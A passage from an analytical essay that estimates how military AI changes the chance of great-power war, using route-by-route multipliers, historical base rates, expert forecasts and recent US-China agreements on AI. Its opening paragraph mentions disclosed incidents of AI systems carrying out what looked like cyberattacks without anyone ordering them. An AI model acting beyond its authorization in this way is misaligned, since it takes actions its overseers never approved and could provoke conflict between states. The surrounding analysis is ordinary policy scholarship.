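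None of these incidents is known to have caused a crisis between states. That is only mildly reassuring, because even if one in ten such incidents led to a crisis, Anthropic's first four would probably have led to none. The cases also come from companies that chose to disclose them, and armed forces have more reason to keep similar failures secret.

The incidents do show that an AI system can carry out what looks like an attack without anyone ordering it. If an American model broke into a Chinese military network, Chinese officials would have to judge whether the US government had ordered the intrusion. American officials could explain that it was an accident only if they knew it had happened.

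## Adjusting the historical rate for AI

The starting estimate of 12 percent for the next ten years implies a yearly rate of about 1.28 percent. AI is unlikely to change every part of that rate equally. A drone that fires by mistake affects the risk of accidental war, while better intelligence about a rival's army mostly affects decisions to attack or to join a war. An AI multiplier should therefore apply only to the part of the rate covered by the evidence behind it.

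### Applying a multiplier to one route

If a route makes up a share s of the total rate r, and AI multiplies that route by m, then:

new rate = r × (1 + s × (m − 1))

Suppose the total rate of war is 2 percent a year and accidents cause 3 percent of wars. Making accidental wars ten times as frequent raises the total to about 2.5 percent. If misperception matters in 30 percent of wars, doubling the frequency of those wars raises the total slightly more, to 2.6 percent.

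The starting share matters as much as the multiplier, and it is very uncertain for accidents. In the table, the total stays at 2 percent a year and only the share varies.

| Share of wars that begin by accident | Where the share comes from | Total if accidents double | Total if accidents are ten times as frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Best estimate from 95 interstate wars | 2.01% | 2.1% |
| 3% | Upper limit from the same wars | 2.06% | 2.5% |
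| 12% | Middle case of the three-route formula | 2.2% | 4.2% |
| 26% | Upper limit from ten great-power wars | 2.5% | 6.7% |

Two people who agree that AI will make accidents ten times as frequent could therefore disagree by a factor of three about the total risk.

The 30 percent figure for misperception may overstate its role, because a false belief can be present in a war without having caused it. If better information would have prevented only a third of those wars, the share is 10 percent, and doubling it gives a total of 2.2 percent. If leaders already misjudge something important in 70 percent of crises, AI can make such crises at most 1.4 times as common, although it could still make each error more dangerous.

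The formula also works for improvements. If misperception causes 30 percent of wars, halving the number of those wars would lower the total from 2 to 1.7 percent. If accidents cause 3 percent of wars, they would have to become six times as frequent to cancel that reduction.

### Accidents and false alarms

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) identifies speed, autonomy and unpredictability as the features of military AI that create new ways for conflicts to escalate.

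The speed of AI seems more dangerous in conventional fighting than in nuclear warning. AI doesn't make a ballistic missile fly faster, and software that checks a radar track in seconds could give a president more time to think. In conventional fighting, if one side's weapons react within seconds, the other side has a strong reason to let its own weapons do the same. More soldiers could then die before either government had met, and a clash would be more likely to reach 1,000 deaths without anyone having decided to continue it.

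The United States also plans to connect its nuclear and conventional command systems more closely. Fujimoto and Benz describe a Pentagon strategy, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, that uses AI to organise information from all the services. One of its five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command and control. Connecting the systems could help officers spot a false alarm by comparing more sources, but it could also remove the protection that independent radars and satellites gave during the 1979 false alarm.

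Forged evidence is an old problem, and AI makes it easier to produce. In July 1870 Otto von Bismarck, Prussia's chief minister, shortened a telegram about a meeting between his king and the French ambassador so that it read like an insult, and released it to the press. France declared war six days later, though both governments had other reasons to fight. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that advanced AI could enable large-scale deception, including by third parties.

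A forged video can't make a missile appear on radar, so forgeries are more likely to matter in crises that last days, when governments also have time to check them. A less obvious danger is that leaders will stop believing true messages. For example, a president who knows that anyone can fake a voice may doubt a genuine call from Beijing admitting to an accident.

Unintended acts by autonomous systems will probably become more common because armed forces will have more of them. But many incidents will be less dangerous than a collision between crewed aircraft, because nobody will be on board. If incidents became three times as common and each was half as likely to lead to war, the overall risk of war from accidents would be 1.5 times as high.

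Given these effects, a multiplier of 2 for this route seems reasonable, with a range from 0.7 to 5. The low end applies if AI mostly helps people catch errors, and the high end if armed forces remove human checks to keep up with their rivals. These numbers are judgements, because the simulations and incidents so far don't measure how often accidents lead to war.

### Misreadings, allies and wars that widen

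Local wars that widen make up about three-quarters of the middle estimate, so even small changes in this route matter. If the number of local wars, the chance that a great power fights in one, and the chance that a rival then fights that power each rose by 10 percent, the route's contribution to the estimate would rise by 33 percent.

Better intelligence should help somewhat. Software that reads satellite images quickly can reveal a military build-up earlier, which gives the target time to prepare and its allies time to warn the attacker. But the United States saw Russia's build-up around Ukraine in 2021 and 2022 and publicly predicted the invasion, and Russia still invaded. Moscow's worst misjudgement was about how hard Ukrainians would fight, which better satellite intelligence would not have corrected.

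AI may also make armed forces harder to assess. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20, but the two looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. No comparable instrument can show how well a rival's targeting software works or whether it will refuse an unlawful order. Governments could therefore know less about what a rival's forces can do, even if they know more about where those forces are.

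AI could raise or lower the risk that alliances lead to war. The Pentagon is extending its command system to key partners, though Fujimoto and Benz report that American government auditors have told it to develop a framework for measuring progress. If Japan and the United States saw the same picture of a clash at sea, they could agree within minutes on who had fired first. Washington would then find it harder to stay out by citing doubt about who was responsible. That would make it more likely to join a war, but Beijing would know this and might be less likely to start one.

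Disagreement between allies' systems could be worse than a lack of information. Suppose a Japanese system reports that a Chinese drone attacked a patrol boat, while an American system attributes the damage to a collision. Japan might believe that its defense treaty with the United States applied, even if the United States did not. If Japan acted first, the United States would face a war already under way over an attack it wasn't sure had happened. China might meanwhile interpret the American delay as permission to go further.

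There is almost no direct evidence on how AI will change the historical rate, and allies could not join a war in the simulations with language models. A multiplier of 1.1, with a range from 0.8 to 1.5, reflects a weak expectation that faster crises and cheap autonomous weapons will raise the risk slightly more than better intelligence lowers it. Someone who expects more from better intelligence could reasonably choose a multiplier below 1.

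### Fear of a rival's lead in AI

A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage from AI has a motive for preventive war. Much of the discussion concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at most kinds of work. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI for themselves or deny them to others. They use a framework of variables that shape the pressure to attack.

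Leaders would start such a war only if they believed that AI could shift the balance of power decisively, that a rival was close to achieving this, that an attack would stop the rival, and that retaliation would be less bad than waiting.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives reasons to doubt each step. Without concrete evidence, policymakers may dismiss the threat as science fiction. An attack might fail to eliminate the rival's programme. It is also hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless.

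The first of these reasons may not last. On whether the AI race makes war more likely, the newsletter Import AI answers "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". It notes that informing leaders about AI could therefore raise the risk. The Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence", but the change of name alone doesn't show that American leaders expect anyone to gain a decisive advantage.

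The Cuban missile crisis is the best counterargument. The United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in 1962 to prevent a change in the balance of power, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that a state might do so again if a rival's AI was clearly improving itself very quickly. Taiwan also makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a fight over AI could merge with the existing dispute over the island. The 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities show that states do attack technology programmes, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

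Some writers propose keeping the peace through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states would sabotage any rival's bid to dominate through AI, and the prospect of sabotage would discourage such bids. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that cyberattacks and sabotage might not do enough damage, and that eventual escalation seems plausible unless the rivals reduce the threats they pose to each other. It also notes that deterrence could delay very advanced AI and leave more time to make it safe.

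The objection about escalation is serious because data centres are on a rival's territory. A government whose computers fail for unknown reasons might suspect sabotage, and one that suffers real sabotage might retaliate with force.

### When there is nothing to multiply

A multiplier is useless for a route with no historical rate, because any number times zero is still zero. No state has fought a preventive war against a nuclear-armed great power. Any such risk from AI has to enter the calculation as a separate amount:

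new rate = adjusted historical rate + rate of the new route

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that in the next ten years a great power will see a rival's AI lead as a threat to its survival, and a 10 percent chance that it would then start a war. This adds 1 percentage point to the risk of war over the decade, or about 0.1 points a year. With 2 and 5 percent, the increase is 0.01 points a year, and with 20 percent for both, it is 0.4 points. None of these inputs comes from data.

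The method fails more completely if AI changes the conditions that produced the historical rate. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) considers breakthroughs that would prevent the United States from responding to an attack, for example by defeating the systems it relies on for retaliation. The paper points out that such systems take a long time to replace. Construction of the first US *Columbia*-class missile submarine formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class should serve until late in the century.

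If AI made submarines easy to find in 2032, the peace since 1945 would no longer be a good reference class. Nuclear powers would again have to worry about losing their weapons in a first strike, and every route to war would become more dangerous at the same time. Forecasters would need a new base rate, perhaps from years when at least one side's forces were vulnerable, but there are very few such years.

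The essays in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) discuss the unsettled question of whether AGI would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive abilities to more people. Only the first outcome would directly threaten a great power's ability to retaliate.

### What people predicted of earlier technologies

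People have often expected a new technology to end war or make it inevitable. When the first Atlantic telegraph cable opened in 1858, enthusiasts predicted that quick communication would bring peace between nations, and many liberals hoped that railways and the trade they carried would do the same. Great powers then fought each other three times between 1859 and 1870. In 1960 the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow warned that some nuclear bombs would certainly go off within ten years if the arms race continued, but none went off in war.

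The record of great-power wars doesn't isolate the effect of any of these inventions:

| Period | Technology | Great-power wars begun |
|---|---|---|
| 1816–1845 | Before telegraphs and railways were widespread | 0 in 30 years |
| 1846–1956 | Telegraphs and railways | 10 in 111 years |
| 1957–2026 | Intercontinental missiles and early-warning computers | 0 in 70 years |

This table does not establish that the telegraph caused wars or that missiles prevented them, because other things changed at the same time. The middle period also includes the unification of Italy and Germany, and missiles arrived together with large nuclear arsenals. Even for 1914, where the case for blaming railways is strongest, Trachtenberg doubts that timetables took the decision to go to war away from politicians.

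The failed predictions are a good reason to distrust extreme multipliers for the total risk, but a much weaker reason to distrust them for the risk from accidents. If missiles and computers had raised the chance of accidental great-power war to about 1.5 percent a year, ten times the middle estimate, there would still have been a 35 percent chance of no such war in 70 years. The predictions may also have failed partly because people acted on the warnings. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled.

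Unlike the early-warning computers of the Cold War, AI can recommend what to do as well as report what it detects. But the historical rate already includes several decades of automated warning and its faults. The multiplier should therefore be based on a comparison between AI and the systems it replaces. This is a reason to set the multiplier lower than a comparison with unaided humans would suggest.

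### The adjusted estimate

The table splits the starting rate of 1.28 percent among the three routes in the same proportions as the earlier formula's middle case, then applies the judgements above. Deliberate attack gets a multiplier of only 1.1 (range 0.9 to 1.5) because fear of a rival's AI lead is counted in a separate row.

| Route | Before AI | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate attack for other reasons | 0.19% | × 0.9 | × 1.1 | × 1.5 |
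| Local war that widens | 0.94% | × 0.8 | × 1.1 | × 1.5 |
| Accident or false alarm | 0.15% | × 0.7 | × 2 | × 5 |
| Preventive war over AI | None | + 0.01% | + 0.1% | + 0.4% |
| Total per year | 1.28% | 1.04% | 1.64% | 2.85% |
| Chance in ten years | 12% | 10% | 15% | 25% |

In the middle case, AI raises the ten-year risk from 12 to 15 percent. Accidents account for about 40 percent of the increase, although they are the least likely route before the adjustment for AI. Preventive war over AI and wars that widen account for most of the rest.

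The uncertainty about the historical rate is still larger than this adjustment. Applying the middle judgements to the original range of 6 to 18 percent gives 8 to 22 percent. Combining the low judgements with the low end of that range, and the high judgements with the high end, gives 5 to 34 percent. Leaving the estimate at 12 percent would not be an obvious mistake, but nobody has the evidence to justify multiplying the whole rate by ten.

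Each multiplier is also an average over ten years in which AI will change a lot. If the accident multiplier is 1 for the first five years and 3 for the next five, the average is 2, but the accident risk in 2036 is three times the historical level. A forecast for a later decade should start from 3.

### How the result compares with forecasts

In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, an American policy institute, held three workshops on how crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China might escalate. Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025), in *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, report the results. Thirty-six experts and skilled forecasters took part. Each of the invented crises took place in 2029 and began with 25 deaths, and participants estimated the chance of escalation through five further steps:

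1. another 100 deaths
2. a nuclear alert by the adversary
3. the adversary's use of a nuclear weapon in the region
4. American nuclear use
5. a nuclear attack on an American state

For one crisis with China, participants' estimates of the chance of reaching the last step, all-out nuclear war, varied by twenty orders of magnitude. If the crisis happened once a second, one participant's figures implied a war after about eleven seconds, and another's implied one after more than 2,000 times the age of the universe. Estimates didn't depend on whether a participant was a forecaster or a subject expert.

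The adjusted estimate of 10 to 25 percent looks far more certain than 36 people's estimates of the chance of a nuclear attack on an American state. This is partly because it concerns a great-power war with at least 1,000 deaths, which has happened before, while such an attack has not. It also reflects only one set of judgements, so it understates how much informed people would disagree.

Estimates differ even more when an outcome takes several steps. Someone who gives each of the five steps a 10 percent chance puts the chance of reaching the last one at 1 in 100,000, while someone who gives each step 1 percent puts it at 1 in 10 billion. If AI doubled the chance of every step, the first person's estimate would rise 32-fold, to about 1 in 3,000. AI could therefore affect how far a war escalates more than whether it starts.

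Participants agreed more about what would happen after the first nuclear weapon was used. In about two-thirds of cases, their estimates implied that a nuclear war was more likely to stop after the adversary used nuclear weapons regionally than to continue to American nuclear use, and least likely to reach a nuclear strike on a US state. That fits the assumption that most great-power wars would stay well short of all-out nuclear war, though agreement among experts who lack data is weak support.

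The Carnegie participants estimated how given crises would unfold, not how AI would change them. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) is closer to the subject. It reports forecasts by professional forecasters at Metaculus, a forecasting platform.

| Event before 2028 | Median forecast |
|---|---|
| The United States makes a neural network an essential part of its nuclear command systems | 20% |
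| China does the same | 15% |
| American and Chinese forces have an air or sea incident with military casualties | 19% |
| China uses force in contested territory, with at least five deaths | 27% |
| China formally abandons its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first | 5% |

The first two figures understate how likely the forecasters thought the change was, because the questions also required public reports of it by 2038. One forecaster gave the United States a 60 percent chance of making the change and a 35 percent chance that it would then become public, for a combined 21 percent. For China, the same forecaster gave 70 and 15 percent, for a combined 11 percent or so. The forecasters as a group thought China was more likely than the United States to adopt neural networks, even though China's median in the table is lower.

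They expected limited uses, such as removing noise from signals or planning missile trajectories, possibly alongside older systems that could check the results. These uses would justify a smaller multiplier than software that selects targets, which the question would also have counted.

The 19 percent forecast for an incident is equivalent to about 4 percent a year, or one incident every 25 years. About that long has passed since the 2001 collision that killed a Chinese pilot. If one in twenty such incidents led to war (an invented figure), these two countries alone would add 0.2 percentage points to the annual risk of war. In the table of adjusted rates, the risk from accidents among all great powers is 0.15 percent a year before AI and 0.3 percent after it, so the two estimates roughly agree.

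*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that more recent writers differ dramatically on how likely preventive war is, so the range from 0.01 to 0.4 percent a year may still be too narrow. The most useful new forecast would be a pair of probabilities of war from the same people, one assuming that armed forces adopt AI widely and one assuming that they don't. The ratio between the two would be a direct estimate of the AI multiplier.

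### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials have discussed the dangers of AI since 2024, but they have put few details in writing.

| Date | Subject | What is in writing |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Human control of nuclear weapons | A White House statement, with a matching Chinese account |
| September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents | Statements from both governments |
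| September 2026 | Crisis communication between the two militaries | A Chinese statement that both sides will sign a memorandum |
| November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions made with AI | No explanation from either side of how it will work |

In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. Tsinghua CISS, a Chinese university research centre, also describes this as a consensus between the leaders. The statement covers the final decision but not the software that produces the warning or the advice. Stanislav Petrov's superiors would also have controlled the final decision in 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system falsely reported a missile attack to him.

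The September 2026 agreement followed a summit in Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements in which both governments promise a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and another round of talks in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports the planned military memorandum and describes the Chinese statement as giving few details. The public wording doesn't define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one or specify who will answer.

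The November agreement is the vaguest. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it in two ways in a television interview, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". A drone that fires on a patrol boat on its own would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. Neither side has explained how the agreement will work, as Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

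Earlier efforts justify some scepticism. Officials described a 2024 meeting in Geneva as the first of several, but News Times' *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race* (2026) reports that no more took place. The Americans had wanted to discuss misuse of AI, and the Chinese export controls. Both countries also declined to join a declaration at an international summit in Spain on military AI, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

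A working channel would still be useful. Kwong and colleagues report that hotlines featured prominently at all three workshops. Participants knew that an adversary might refuse to answer, that fighting could cut the line, and that both sides might distrust what they heard, but they generally thought the benefits outweighed the risks.

If AI causes a third of the dangerous incidents in the accident route and half of those are settled through the channel, the route's rate would fall by a sixth, from 0.30 to 0.25 percent a year. The ten-year risk of a great-power war would fall by less than half a percentage point. The total risk would change little, but a hotline costs very little, and some of the wars it prevented could have been nuclear.

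Other measures address the fear of a rival's lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* argues that the United States could lower the chance of preventive war by making its adversaries more confident that it won't use AI to trample them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the United States better able to withstand a rival's advances, whoever leads. Resilience looks easier to achieve, because it doesn't require a rival to believe a promise about software it can't inspect.

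### Signs that should change the estimate

Even strong evidence about one route to war should usually change the total risk only a little. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the accident multiplier is 5 and an 80 percent chance that it is 1.25, which averages to 2. Then an event occurs that is four times as likely if the multiplier is 5 as if it is 1.25. The two figures become equally likely and the average rises to about 3.1, but the ten-year risk of war rises only from 15 to 17 percent.

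For accidents, the most important sign would be a nuclear power letting AI assess warnings without a separate system to check it, or allowing weapons near a rival's forces to fire without approval. Either should raise the multiplier towards 5. Published rules for the US-China channel, regular tests of it and a real incident that both governments settled through it should lower the multiplier. Another summit statement without procedures should hardly change the multiplier.

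Evidence about wars that widen deserves more attention than it gets, because multiplying the risk of widening by 1.5 adds more to the total than multiplying the risk of accidents by 4. Forecasters should look for experiments in which serving officials handle the same crisis with and without AI advice, especially if the officials must decide whether to help an ally. A real crisis in which allies' systems gave conflicting reports of who had attacked would also be informative, regardless of the outcome.

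The added risk of preventive war should rise if leaders start describing a rival's AI programme as a threat to their state's survival, if they move military forces to back that claim, or if someone sabotages a major data centre and the victim blames a great power. It should fall if the leading countries' AI capabilities stay close, since none would then have to fear a rival's decisive advantage. Credible evidence that AI can locate missile submarines would require a new base rate instead of a larger multiplier.

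One more year without a great-power war should barely change the estimated historical rate. If Korea is counted as a great-power war, the rate falls from 1.5 ÷ 81 to 1.5 ÷ 82, or from 1.85 to 1.83 percent a year.
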